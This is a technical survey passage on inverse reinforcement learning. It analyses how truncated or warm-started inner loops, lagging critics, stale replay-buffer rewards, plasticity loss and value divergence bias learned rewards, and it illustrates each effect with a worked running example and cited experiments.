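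*Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) applies the same idea to continuous control with a black-box simulator. At each time step, the method samples many control sequences of length K from the current state, giving more weight to those with lower learned cost. It then adjusts the cost until the weighted sequences resemble the expert's next K steps. The paper proves that if the two K-step distributions differ by less than ε in Kullback–Leibler divergence at every step of a T-step task, the distributions of visited states differ by less than T√(ε/2) in total variation. This bound grows linearly with T, whereas copying the expert's actions can give quadratic growth. However, for a 1,000-step task, ε must be below 2 × 10⁻⁸ to guarantee a distance below 0.1. The theorem covers the behaviour of the K-step controller and does not bound the error in the learned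 cost.

Xu and colleagues tested different horizons K on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 1,000-step episodes, where the expert scored about 3,222. With K = 5, the score reached 1,000 within a few iterations and then settled at 1,100. With K = 20, it passed 3,000 in under a million simulator steps and reached 3,072. With K = 100, it took more than ten million steps to pass 3,000 and finished at 3,083. In principle, a flexible cost function could have taken the shape of the long-run value function and made K = 5 sufficient, but in this experiment it did not. They also warn that local optimisation may tie the learned cost to the optimiser, a question they leave to future work.

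### A cheap planner beyond the horizon

Setting the value beyond the horizon to zero is crude. Barnes and colleagues use a better estimate for route planning in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). Their states are road segments, rewards are negative costs, and each trip ends at a destination with zero reward. Ordinary maximum-entropy value iteration starts with information only at the destination, so it needs at least as many sweeps as there are segments on the longest of the shortest paths. Barnes and colleagues instead initialize each segment's value to the reward of the best route from there to the destination, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly, and then run H sweeps of the soft Bellman equations. The resulting policy is stochastic for H steps and then follows the best route.

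The change removes most of the truncation error. In the running example, the best-route value of s1 is already 10θ, so even zero sweeps would give the correct answer. More generally, the soft value of a state exceeds the ordinary optimal value by at most log|A|/(1 − γ), where |A| is the number of actions, because that is the most entropy a policy can collect. If the inner loop starts from the ordinary optimal values, its error after n sweeps is at most

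γⁿ log|A| / (1 − γ)

whereas a start from zero adds a term proportional to the size of the rewards. A distant reward now affects the first sweep, so the corridor problem disappears.

Barnes and colleagues applied the method to a road network with 200 million states, 110 million training routes and up to 360 million reward parameters. Training took 1.4 GPU-years. In tests on nine metropolitan areas, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the ordinary maximum-entropy method. The better starting values alone, with no limit on H, made training 16% faster without reducing accuracy.

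The gain in accuracy from the horizon is small. With the largest reward model, the learned reward's best route exactly matched the driver's 50.3% of the time, compared with 50.1% for the full maximum-entropy method and 49.9% for H = 1, and the paper's threshold for statistical significance is a lenient p < 0.122. The much larger improvements it reports, 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers, are relative to hand-tuned travel-time costs. Still, the accuracy figures are unusually good evidence about the reward, because Barnes and colleagues compute them with an exact shortest-path search, so the reward works with a different solver from the one that trained it.

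They suggest that H = 10 does best because drivers themselves weigh alternatives over a short stretch and approximate the rest. If so, the truncated model describes the expert better than the exact one, and "truncation error" is the wrong name for the difference. A finite H also removed a numerical problem, because it keeps the soft value finite. Their decision process has no discounting, and the full method's soft value sums over every possible route, including routes with loops. This sum can become infinite when detours add almost no cost. When the learned costs came close to zero, the full method sometimes failed to converge and its loss jumped.

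### When a shorter horizon predicts better

The claim of Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is stronger: with few demonstrations, a horizon shorter than the expert's gives better results even when computing is free. They study the discount factor instead of a number of sweeps, which has a similar effect. Let γ₀ be the expert's discount factor, γ̂ the one used in learning, N the number of expert state-action pairs, R_max the largest reward and |Π| the number of policies that can be optimal under γ̂. They bound the learner's loss in value, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

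(2R_max / (1 − γ̂)²) × √( log(|S||Π|/δ) / 2N ) + R_max (γ₀ − γ̂) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂))

where |S| is the number of states. The first part is the risk of overfitting, which grows with γ̂, and the rest is the cost of planning with the wrong discount factor, which shrinks as γ̂ approaches γ₀. An intermediate γ̂ minimises the sum.

The bound is too loose to indicate much more than a direction. For γ₀ = 0.99 and γ̂ = 0.9, the term for the wrong discount factor alone allows a loss of 90R_max, and no policy can lose more than 100R_max. The supporting argument is also flawed. The paper states that |Π| is 1 when γ̂ = 0 and grows from there. But its definition allows a separate reward for every state-action pair, so any deterministic policy can be made optimal at γ̂ = 0 by rewarding the action it takes in each state. A short horizon can limit the choice of policies only if something else restricts the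 reward, for instance if the reward depends on the state alone.

The experiments are more convincing. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of grid world with γ₀ = 0.99. They tried 20 discount factors per problem, fitted a reward for each on 80% of the data and chose among them on the other 20%. They counted the states in which the resulting policy disagreed with the expert. The best discount factor was below 0.99 for both algorithms they tested and for every amount of data.

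These results are consistent with the inflated θ in the running example. Each policy in the comparison used the same γ̂ at test time as in training, so the experiments show that the reward and the short horizon together predict the expert's actions well. They do not test whether the reward would be accurate for an agent with the expert's own horizon. Truncation is therefore acceptable for predicting behaviour in the same environment, with the horizon chosen on held-out data, but not for learning a reward to give to a stronger planner.

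### Stopping at a tolerance

Rust's nested fixed point algorithm runs the inner loop to convergence rather than to a chosen horizon. On a computer, convergence means that a sweep changed the values by less than some tolerance τ, so a loose tolerance also truncates the loop.

The error in V can be much larger than the tolerance, just as it can be much larger than the Bellman residual. In the running example, sweep n changes V(s1) by 0.9ⁿ⁻¹θ and leaves an error nine times as large. With τ = 0.01 and θ near its correct value, the inner loop stops after 32 sweeps. V(s1) is then too low by about 0.08, and the fitted θ is 0.253 instead of 0.244.

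Stopping early also makes the number of sweeps depend on θ. As θ rises past 0.262, the stopping rule requires a 33rd sweep, and V(s1) jumps by 0.009. The computed likelihood is therefore smooth except for small jumps. These jumps can cause large errors in an optimiser that estimates gradients by finite differences, solving the inner problem at θ and at θ + h and dividing the change by h. If a jump falls between the two points and h is 0.001, the estimated slope of V(s1) is about 19 instead of 10. With h = 0.0001 it is about 100. Reducing h, which normally makes finite differences more accurate, makes this error worse, so the inner tolerance has to be much smaller than h. The reward gradient from the first section doesn't use differencing and so avoids this problem, although it is still subject to the bias in θ.

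### Using the expert's policy in place of the inner solution

Economists found a way to avoid solving the inner problem repeatedly without stopping the inner loop early. The expert presumably already acts optimally, so the demonstrations provide an estimate of the optimal policy. Hotz and Miller's conditional choice probability method first estimates how often the expert takes each action in each state. It then computes the soft value of that estimated policy under the current reward and uses it in place of the optimal soft value.

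Sanghvi and colleagues put this method and the nested fixed point algorithm into one framework. In both, the outer loop maximises the likelihood of a policy of the form

π_θ(a|s) = softmax of Q_θ^π̃(s, a)

where Q_θ^π̃ is the soft value under reward r_θ if the agent follows a reference policy π̃ after the first action. In the nested fixed point algorithm, π̃ is π_θ itself, which is why every change of θ needs a new inner solution. In the conditional choice probability method, π̃ is the estimated expert policy and stays fixed. The discounted frequencies of future states under a fixed policy do not depend on the reward, so the programmer computes them once. After that, each new reward takes one matrix multiplication.

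A variant of the running example with repeated decisions shows why the substitution works. In s1 the agent now chooses at every step between staying, which pays θ, and leaving for the zero-reward state. The expert stays with probability 0.9. In the exact solution leaving has Q = 0 and staying has Q = ln 9, so V(s1) = ln(9 + 1) = 2.303 and θ = ln 9 − 0.9 × 2.303 = 0.125. Now take the expert's policy as given and write W for its soft value in s1. The entropy of a 90/10 choice is 0.325, so

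W = 0.9 × (θ + 0.9W) + 0.325

This equation is linear and involves no maximisation. Solving it for W gives the log-odds of staying, θ + 0.9W, as 5.26θ + 1.54. Setting the log-odds to ln 9 again gives θ = 0.125.

In practice, the estimated policy contains errors. Suppose the estimate for s1 is 0.8, perhaps because the economist pooled it with similar states, while the expert's actual choices in s1 remain 90/10. The fitted θ is then 0.165, an error of 0.040. If the estimate is 0.85, the fitted θ is 0.136, an error of 0.011. Halving the error in the policy thus reduces the error in the reward by almost a factor of four. The envelope theorem again explains why, because a small departure from the optimal policy lowers the soft value only to second order. This does not hold for truncation, where the missing rewards enter the value directly.

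Aguirregabiria and Mira's nested pseudo-likelihood algorithm reduces the remaining error by fitting the reward repeatedly, using each fitted policy as the reference policy for the next round. In the example, the first fitted policy stays 90% of the time because θ was chosen to match the data, so the second round returns 0.125. In larger problems the fitted policy rarely matches the data this closely and more rounds are necessary, but Sanghvi and colleagues cite fewer than ten as typical. This effectively swaps the two loops, since the reward converges fully for each policy and the policy changes only a few times.

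Aguirregabiria and Mira proved that the repetition converges to the nested fixed point solution if the first estimated policy is sufficiently close to the optimal one in soft value. How close it must be depends on the problem. As with any repeated substitution, each round must shrink small errors in the reference policy. When the reward model can reproduce the expert and data are plentiful, the second-order effect ensures this near the solution, but not for an estimate that starts far away.

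Experiments by Sanghvi and colleagues show when the first estimate is too poor. In a grid world with obstacles, three features described every state, so a few trajectories were enough to estimate the expert's feature totals but not its action probabilities in each state. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning did well with this little data. Both approximate methods did badly on the likelihood of the expert's path and on a direct measure of distance between rewards, and caught up only with more trajectories. In a version of MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, each of 10,000 states had its own feature. All three methods did badly there with few trajectories and performed equally well from about 400. On a third task, with neural-network rewards, the three methods performed the same at every amount of data.

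The savings in training time were large and grew with the problem.

| Task | Exact inner solution | Nested pseudo-likelihood | Conditional choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, 10,000 states | 4,196 s | 589 s | 194 s |
| Objectworld, 16 × 16 grid | 32 s | 4.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Objectworld, 64 × 64 grid | 10,699 s | 341 s | 104 s |

All these tasks have discrete states, and the methods use a table of transition probabilities. A method with a neural-network critic would still have to approximate the value of the reference policy, and the second-order protection covers errors in the policy but not errors in that approximation.

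### Inner loops that lengthen over time

The inner loops can be short at first and longer later, because gradient bias does little harm until the true gradient has shrunk to a similar size.

*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that a schedule of this kind converges when both the reward and the soft Q-function are wide two-layer neural networks. The inner loop is soft Q-learning. Each step samples a transition, computes the Bellman residual and adjusts the Q-network's weights to reduce it. At outer round k, counting from zero, the inner loop starts again from the original random weights and runs for k + 2 steps. It returns the average of the weights over these steps, which is less noisy than the final weights.

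The same schedule works in the running example, with sweeps in place of sampled steps. With θ starting at 0 and an outer step size of 0.05, it overshoots to 0.453 after six rounds because the early inner loops are short. The inflation shrinks as the loops lengthen. After 30 rounds and 495 sweeps in total, θ is 0.257 and still falling towards 0.244. With five sweeps in every round, θ would have settled at 0.596.

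The theorem shows that, over K outer rounds, the average error in the policy's log-probabilities falls at least as fast as K^(−1/4), and so does the average squared gradient of the likelihood if the reward's step size shrinks suitably with K. Each bound also includes a term for the networks' error, which vanishes only as the networks become infinitely wide. The theorem is an advance on Zeng and colleagues' earlier proof because it replaces exact policy values with a finite number of sampled updates.

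Over K outer rounds, the guarantee requires 2 + 3 + … + (K + 1) = K(K + 3)/2 inner steps, which grows as K². A thousand outer rounds take 501,500 inner steps. To bring the bound on the average squared gradient down to ε, K has to grow as ε⁻⁴ and the total number of inner steps as ε⁻⁸, so halving ε multiplies the inner steps by 256. Zhang and colleagues say they also developed a single-loop algorithm because of this computational burden. They test the single-loop algorithm on simulated robots, so the evidence for the lengthening schedule is theoretical.

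The theorem also assumes that the network's version of the soft Bellman update is a contraction on the sampled data, as the exact update is when the values are stored in a table. If that assumption fails, more inner steps may move the values further from the solution.

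## Value estimates that lag behind a changing reward

Truncation biases the reward because every inner loop starts from zero. A warm start begins from the previous outer step's values and policy, so the sweeps accumulate. In the running example, five sweeps turn the old value V of s1 into 0.590V + 4.095θ. Once θ stops changing, repeating this update brings V to its exact value, 10θ, so the outer loop can converge only to θ = 0.244, compared with 0.596 for five sweeps from zero. Even one sweep per outer step removes the bias at the fixed point. In the corridor example, the delayed reward now reaches the start after a few outer steps, whereas it never did without the warm start.

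The error that remains appears while θ is moving. With one sweep per outer step,

V(s1) = θ_k + 0.9 θ_{k−1} + 0.81 θ_{k−2} + …

where θ_k is the current reward. This is ten times a weighted average of past rewards, whose average age is nine steps. If θ rises by 0.001 at every step, V(s1) is always 0.09 too low. At γ = 0.99 the average age is 99 steps and the shortfall is 9.9.

### How far the policy can fall behind

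Zeng and colleagues bound the lag for their algorithm, which makes one policy update per reward update. At step k, the algorithm computes the exact soft Q-function of the current policy π_k under the current reward θ_k. It takes the softmax of those values as the new policy, then samples trajectories from that policy to estimate the learner's term in the reward gradient. The tracking error e_k is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between this Q-function and the optimal soft Q-function for θ_k.

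With the reward still at θ_{k−1}, the policy update shrinks the gap to at most γe_{k−1}. The new policy's value is at least the result of one soft Bellman sweep applied to the old Q-function and at most the optimal value, and the sweep is a contraction.

Then the reward moves. With L_r again the limit on the length of ∇r, a change of size Δ in θ alters each individual reward by at most L_rΔ. It alters the discounted total by at most L_qΔ, where L_q = L_r/(1 − γ). Both Q-functions in the gap can shift by that much, in opposite directions. Hence

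e_k ≤ γ e_{k−1} + 2L_q ‖θ_k − θ_{k−1}‖

For a constant step size α, the last term has a limit. The sampled reward gradient is the difference of two discounted sums, neither longer than L_q, so θ moves by at most 2αL_q and the recursion adds at most 4αL_q² per step. The error bound then levels off at

4αL_q² / (1 − γ) = 4αL_r² / (1 − γ)³

In the running example, with α = 0.05, this plateau is 200. The algorithm's true tracking error there is zero, because the only decision comes before s1 and exact evaluation returns V(s1) = 10θ for any policy. The bound is therefore no use as an estimate of the error, but halving the reward step α does halve the plateau. Zeng and colleagues use this scaling to derive their convergence rates, choosing a smaller α for longer runs.

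With sampled gradients, the lag persists even near the solution, where the true gradient is small. The theoretical algorithm uses one expert trajectory and one learner trajectory per step. In the running example at the correct θ, the two agents make different choices 18% of the time, and each time they do, θ jumps by 9α, or 0.45 at α = 0.05.

### The floor left by critic error

The recursion above assumes exact evaluation of the current policy. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022) analyses the same algorithm but allows the estimated Q-function to be wrong by up to ε_app at each step. Its bounds on the average policy error and the average squared reward gradient both include a term proportional to ε_app, regardless of the reward step size.

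Extending the recursion shows where such a term comes from. Suppose the critic is always within ε of the current policy's Q-function. At each decision, the softmax of the wrong values gives up at most 2ε of soft value compared with the softmax of the right ones. The new policy can make this sacrifice again at every later decision, which adds up to a discounted loss of at most 2γε/(1 − γ):

e_k ≤ γ e_{k−1} + 2L_q ‖θ_k − θ_{k−1}‖ + 2γε/(1 − γ)

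Shrinking α removes only the middle term. The sum of the remaining terms levels off at 2γε/(1 − γ)², which is 180ε at γ = 0.9 and 19,800ε at γ = 0.99.

For small ε, this is very pessimistic. By the envelope theorem, a small departure from the correct softmax causes only a second-order loss, at most ε²/2. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, replacing 2ε with ε²/2 lowers the floor from 18 to 0.45. The critic's direct error of up to ε must still be added, because the policy is the softmax of the critic's values rather than the exact values.

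The running example shows that the floor is real, which an upper bound alone cannot do. Suppose the critic makes one backup (a single application of the Bellman equation) per reward step, and each backup in s1 comes out 0.1 too high. V(s1) then settles at 10θ + 1, the constant overestimate examined earlier, and the outer loop again stops at θ = 0.144. The step size α does not appear in the calculation, so changing the reward more slowly gives the critic more time to converge but does not correct the value it converges to.

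### One backup per reward step

The bounds suggest that lag is harmful and that slower reward updates are always safer. The running example is simple enough to check this exactly near the solution. Here x is the deviation of θ from 0.244, and y is the deviation of V(s1) from 2.441. When p = 0.9, the learner's term in the gradient, 9p, changes with V at a rate of 9 × 0.9 × p(1 − p) = 0.729.

In the exact nested loop, y = 10x at all times, so each reward step multiplies x by 1 − 7.29α. The deviation shrinks if α is below 2/7.29 = 0.274. Above that, each step overshoots the solution and leaves θ farther away on the other side.

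Now give the critic a single backup per reward step and update the value and the reward simultaneously, each from the old version of the other:

new y = x + 0.9y

new x = x − 0.729α y

Deviations evolve according to two growth factors, the eigenvalues of this pair of equations, whose product is 0.9 + 0.729α. When α exceeds 0.137, half the limit of the exact loop, the product exceeds 1, so at least one factor has magnitude above 1 and the deviations grow. This limit is the same for any number of inner-loop sweeps, even infinitely many, so the instability comes from the order of the updates, not from the incomplete inner loop. Each reward update uses a policy that does not yet reflect the previous reward update.

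If the critic makes its backup first and the reward step uses the new value, the second equation becomes

new x = x − 0.729α × (new y)

The product of the growth factors is now 0.9 for every α. For α between about 0.004 and 5.2, the factors are a complex pair, so the deviations oscillate and shrink by a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per step. The loop becomes unstable only when α reaches 5.21, 19 times the limit of the exact loop. A single backup passes on only a tenth of a reward change's eventual effect, so the sudden over-correction that destabilises the exact loop cannot occur until α is much larger. Lag can therefore narrow or widen the stable range, depending on the update order.

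| Updates | Largest stable α | Shrink factor per reward step at α = 0.1 | Reward steps for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inner loop | 0.274 | 0.271 | 1.8 |
| Simultaneous, 1 sweep | 0.137 | 0.986 | 168 |
| Value first, 1 sweep | 5.21 | 0.949 | 44 |
| Value first, 5 sweeps | 1.07 | 0.768 | 8.7 |
| Value first, 22 sweeps | 0.33 | 0.314 | 2.0 |

The three value-first rows all need about 44 sweeps for a tenfold reduction. Dividing the sweeps among more reward steps does not lower that total here, and each additional reward step needs new trajectories from the learner.

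Stability is also a weak guarantee. At α = 0.1, small oscillations in the value-first, one-sweep version have a period of 23 steps, and large ones do more damage. Starting from θ = 0 and V(s1) = 0, θ climbs to 0.89 by the fifth reward step, 3.7 times the correct value. It then falls for 16 steps to −0.06, which has the wrong sign. At both extremes the learner goes about 90% of the time, because θ turns around when the computed gradient passes through zero, which is when the learner matches the expert. A rule that stops training as soon as the behaviours match would therefore stop near the worst possible rewards. The oscillation is visible in a plot of θ over time, so the rule should also require θ to have stayed steady for longer than the critic's memory.

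The limit of 5.21 also applies only to small deviations. At α = 1, the first reward step moves θ from zero to 3.6, about 15 times the correct value.

Deep implementations usually update the policy first. The practical version by Zeng and colleagues trains the policy and Q-networks for 10 episodes from their previous weights, then updates the reward once using five expert and five learner trajectories. The step size is 0.003 for the networks and 0.0001 for the reward. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses k rounds of soft actor-critic followed by n reward steps with the policy frozen. In the running example, a frozen policy gives the same gradient each time, so n steps of size α amount to one step of size nα, and the exact loop's limit on α would fall to 0.274/n. Chen and colleagues counter this by penalizing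 changes in the reward. Their sensitivity tests vary the penalty's settings but not k or n, so their experiments do not show which ratio of updates is best.

### Old rewards in the replay buffer

In the running example, a single number, V(s1), holds all the information retained from earlier rewards. A deep implementation retains such information in several places. The largest is often the replay buffer, a store of past transitions that off-policy algorithms such as soft actor-critic sample repeatedly. Each entry holds a state, an action, the next state and normally the reward computed at the time of collection, which stays the same when the reward function changes.

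Suppose a tenth of the s1 transitions in the buffer still have the initial reward of zero. The critic fits the average, so it learns V(s1) = 9θ instead of 10θ, and the outer loop settles at θ = 0.271. Unlike the lag in the previous calculation, this error lasts as long as the old entries remain. It eventually disappears if the buffer discards its oldest entries, but only shrinks as new entries arrive if the buffer keeps everything.

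One remedy is to recompute the rewards of stored transitions with the current reward function. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), an adversarial imitation method, does this whenever it draws transitions from the buffer. Its reward comes from a classifier trained to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. *PEBBLE* (2021), which learns a reward from people's feedback on an agent's behaviour, recomputes rewards for the whole buffer after each reward update and reports that this stabilised learning and greatly improved performance. Storing no old experience also works, but requires many more interactions with the environment. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods like PEBBLE, describes soft actor-critic as not robust to a changing reward because it reuses past experience, and the on-policy algorithm PPO as more robust.

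A more recent ablation closely resembles the calculation with zeros. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fills the buffer with poor-quality behaviour before training and labels all of it with zero reward. The learning algorithm normally replaces those labels whenever the reward model changes. The ablation left them at zero throughout, which made performance worse on a simulated walking task, the only task it covered. This condition is more severe than ordinary lag because the frozen labels never came from a trained reward model.

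All these experiments use learned rewards, which makes them more relevant than most work on changing data, but they do not test the direct effect of critic errors on the reward. In PEBBLE, a person's judgements determine the reward, so a critic error affects it only through the behaviour that the person sees. In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward update compares the expert with the policy that the critic produced, so every critic error feeds directly into the reward. The reported gains are also in task performance, which can be excellent even when the reward is wrong.

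After rewards are recomputed, the states and actions in the buffer still come from old policies. This matters little for the critic if the buffer covers the relevant states, but the learner's term in the reward gradient must be estimated from samples of the current policy. If that term were estimated from a buffer in which a tenth of the episodes came from the initial 50/50 policy, the average would match the expert only when the current policy goes 94.4% of the time. That corresponds to θ = 0.315, a larger error than the one from stale rewards.

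Discriminator-Actor-Critic does not correct this mismatch. Its classifier compares the expert with a mixture of all past policies, and correcting for the mixture would require density estimates that are hard to obtain and add a lot of variance. Omitting the correction worked in practice, but *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) calls the omission a fundamental problem, because nothing guarantees successful imitation when the data in the buffer differ greatly from what the current policy would produce. Zeng and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling new trajectories for each reward update.

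### Critic weights and loss of plasticity

Even with an up-to-date buffer, the critic's weights encode values for earlier rewards until enough gradient steps have changed them. A target network adds further delay because it computes the critic's training targets from an older copy of those weights.

Adam, the optimiser Zeng and colleagues use, also carries gradients from earlier rewards into later critic updates. It steps along a running average of past gradients and scales each step by a running average of their squares. With the usual settings, these averages reach back about 10 and 1,000 updates respectively. Ten episodes of up to 1,000 steps allow thousands of critic updates between reward changes, so little of the old direction should remain by the next reward update. If an implementation changed the reward after every few critic updates, many of those updates would move the critic towards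 targets for a previous reward. These are estimates from Adam's averaging constants, not measurements. Clearing the averages after a large reward change would be a simple precaution.

Delay is harmless in the long run if the critic can still learn the new values. It may be unable to, because networks often lose plasticity, the ability to adapt to changing data, as training goes on. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, link this loss to performance plateaus, overestimated values and insufficient exploration. They organise over 50 proposed remedies and find that general regularisation techniques often work better than those designed for reinforcement learning. The mechanism behind plasticity loss remains unclear.

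Ordinary reinforcement learning already has the conditions for this problem. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) points out that supervised learning starts from random weights, whereas each round of value fitting starts from the weights that best fitted the previous round, even though the data and targets have since changed. A learned reward changes the targets further. This would presumably speed up the loss of plasticity, but this is an inference, since the studies of plasticity described here either keep the reward function fixed or switch between given tasks.

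*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the closest parallel to a warm-started inner loop, trained PPO agents in rounds and changed the data distribution between rounds. It compared networks that kept their weights with networks that were reinitialized each round. For two kinds of change, the warm-started networks did clearly worse as the rounds went on. A warm start can therefore remove truncation bias but introduce a different error over many rounds.

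The value function seems to be affected more than the policy. *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset* (2024) describes a method that learns during training how strongly to pull each network back towards its initial weights. In soft actor-critic on two simulated robots, this strength changed mostly for the value function and hardly at all for the policy. Its authors take this as a sign that the value function is the main source of the changing data.

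It is less clear when the critic loses plasticity. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the critic's plasticity in two difficult control tasks with noisy observations and four gradient updates per environment step. After each periodic reset of the network, plasticity dropped again, but less each time. If the same holds under a learned reward, resets would be most useful early, when the reward also changes fastest. However, the experiment suggests that the early losses came from the first noisy transitions dominating the buffer, rather than from a changing reward. On one of the two tasks, the Q-values of the unmodified algorithm also diverged, so plasticity loss does not explain every failure of the critic there.

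Resets carry a risk that does not appear in experiments with a fixed reward. *AltNet* (2025) notes that full resets cause sharp drops in performance. Even an ensemble that resets one network at a time has significant drops, because the untrained network can still choose actions. With a fixed reward, a drop only produces some bad episodes. With a learned reward, the outer loop also responds to the bad behaviour by raising the reward, as if it had been too low. Suppose θ is at its correct value of 0.244 in the running example, and a reset returns the learner to a 50/50 choice. The gradient jumps from 0 to 3.6, and a single reward step with α = 0.05 raises θ to 0.424. Resetting only the critic does not avoid this, because the policy soon follows the critic. A critic trained briefly from scratch also has the truncation bias that the warm start was meant to remove. Reward updates should therefore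 pause after any reset until the policy has recovered.

No published experiment appears to test resets under a reward learned from demonstrations. *Reset & Distill* (2024) studies the nearest case, a sequence of different tasks in which earlier learning impairs later learning, and proposes resets as part of the solution. But each new task brings one abrupt change followed by a long stable period, whereas a learned reward changes slightly thousands of times.

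A test before resetting anything can show whether the critic is only lagging or can no longer learn. With the reward and policy frozen, the old critic continues training while a new one trains from scratch on the same recomputed transitions. Both are then compared with measured returns under the frozen reward. If the old critic catches up, more critic updates per reward step will solve the problem. If its error levels off above the new critic's, it has lost plasticity, and slowing the reward updates will not help.

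## Divergence of bootstrapped values and the use of target networks

A lagging critic can catch up only if each extra update brings it closer to the current policy's values. This always happens with a table of values, but it may not with a neural network. Critics learn by bootstrapping, which means moving one value estimate towards a target that contains another. In a network the two estimates share weights, so an update that raises the first can also raise the second, which moves the target further away.

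### Growth from two tied values

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron et al., 2018) uses the standard example, from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, to explain the problem. In a slightly simplified form, a first state always leads to a second, the second leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero. The critic has one weight, w, and values the first state at w and the second at 2w, so w = 0 is correct.

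At γ = 0.9, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. If the critic fits only that state, w becomes 1.8 times as large, and the second state's value and the next target grow by the same factor. Ten rounds multiply w by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. A smaller critic step size β slows the growth but doesn't stop it, because each update still multiplies w by 1 + 0.8β.

Updates to the second state have the opposite effect, because its target of 1.8w is below its current value of 2w. If a share d of the updates goes to the first state, the expected change in w is

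β × (1.2d − 0.4) × w

so w grows when d is above one third. An agent that starts in the first state has only a tenth of its discounted occupancy there, so a critic trained on that distribution is stable. A critic trained equally on both states is not.

The growth in this example needs all three parts of what Sutton and Barto named the deadly triad: function approximation, bootstrapping, and off-policy data (data from a different policy than the one the critic evaluates). With a table, the second state's value would not follow the first; with measured returns as targets, w would go straight to zero; and with the agent's own data, d would be small enough to prevent the growth. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, attributes the divergence to bootstrapping methods typically not minimising any fixed objective. The reward update in the example with three actions had the same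 defect, so a nested method can lack a fixed objective in both loops.

### What a change of reward does to the critic

For a critic that is linear in its features x(s, a) and evaluates a fixed policy, the expected update is

w ← w + β(b − Aw)

b = E[ x(s, a) r(s, a) ]

A = E[ x(s, a) (x(s, a) − γ x(s′, a′))ᵀ ]

The pairs (s, a) come from the training data, and the next action a′ comes from the policy under evaluation. For soft values, b also includes that policy's entropy bonus. If the updates converge, they converge to the solution of Aw = b. Each update multiplies the difference from that solution by I − βA, which does not depend on b. Doubling every reward therefore doubles the values the critic should reach, but has no direct effect on whether it reaches them.

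The reward does affect A indirectly, through the policy and the data. Suppose the agent can now choose in the second state between staying, which pays θ, and leaving for a state worth zero. The critic gives staying a Q-value of 2w and the first state's only action a Q-value of w. The replay buffer holds episodes from the initial policy, which stayed half the time. On average each episode then has one transition out of the first state and one decision to stay, so the two kinds are equally common. If the current policy stays with probability p,

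A = 2.5 − 2.7p

At p = 0.5, the data match the policy and A is 1.15. As the outer loop raises θ, the learner stays more often, so p rises and A shrinks. Above p = 0.926, A is negative and the critic diverges, even though the outer loop has changed only the reward.

The values are wrong even before that point. At p = 0.9, A is 0.07, and the critic converges to w = θ/0.07. Ignoring entropy, its value for staying is 28.6θ, while the correct value is 5.26θ. An outer loop that relied on this critic would settle on a reward several times too small. Fresh data from the current policy would fix both problems, which is another reason to discard old transitions even after recomputing their rewards.

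### How often deep critics diverged

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured how often variants of the deep Q-network (DQN), an early deep reinforcement learning agent for Atari games, diverged. They ran 336 configurations three times on each of 57 games, for about 20 million frames per run. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in absolute value. They called estimates above this bound "soft divergence".

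No run produced unbounded values, but soft divergence was common. Plain Q-learning, which computes its targets with the network it is training, had it in 61% of runs. Three other changes affected that rate:

| Change to plain Q-learning | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after 10 steps instead of 1 | from 94% down to 21% |
| Larger networks instead of small ones | from 53% up to 67% |
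| Strongly prioritised replay instead of uniform | from 52% up to 77% |

Prioritised replay samples transitions with large errors more often, which makes the data more off-policy. The result for network size contradicted the researchers' hypothesis that larger networks would behave more like lookup tables.

Overestimation also contributed, because a maximum over noisy estimates tends to select one that is too high. A variant that corrects for this, but still bootstraps from the network being trained, had soft divergence in 33% of runs. Double Q-learning, which makes the same correction but bootstraps from a delayed copy, had soft divergence in about 10%. The smoothed maximum in the soft Bellman equations has the same bias. If two equally good actions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.67, their smoothed maximum is about 0.10 too high on average. An excess of 0.1 per backup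 was enough to produce the overestimate of 1.0 in the running example.

These experiments are old and used Q-learning with fixed game rewards, so the percentages are weak evidence about how a current actor-critic algorithm would behave under a learned reward. One of the qualitative findings matters more for inverse reinforcement learning. In some runs the agent played reasonably well with values around 1,000, apparently because the ranking of actions was still roughly right. A correct ranking is enough for a greedy agent, but a softmax policy also requires correct differences between values.

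Second, values often rose above a million and later returned to a plausible range. With a fixed reward, this temporary divergence wastes some training time, but a learned reward also changes while the values are too large. If V(s1) in the running example becomes very large, the learner always goes and the reward update is 8.1 − 9 = −0.9. With a reward step size of 0.05, twenty such updates take θ from 0.244 to −0.66.

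The limit of 100 can serve as an alarm under a learned reward if it is recalculated whenever the reward changes. No soft value can exceed (r_max + log|A|)/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest current reward and |A| is the number of actions. In the running example, this limit is 9.4 at θ = 0.244. The critic that overestimates V(s1) by 1.0 returns only 3.44, so the alarm would miss the error that gave θ = 0.144, although it would catch a diverging critic.

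### Freezing the target

A target network is a second copy of the critic that changes more slowly. The critic in training, usually called the online network, has weights w, and the copy has weights w̄. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, gives the DQN version, in which the target is the reward plus γ times the copy's largest next Q-value. The soft version is

target = r_θ(s, a) + γ log Σ_a′ exp Q(s′, a′; w̄)

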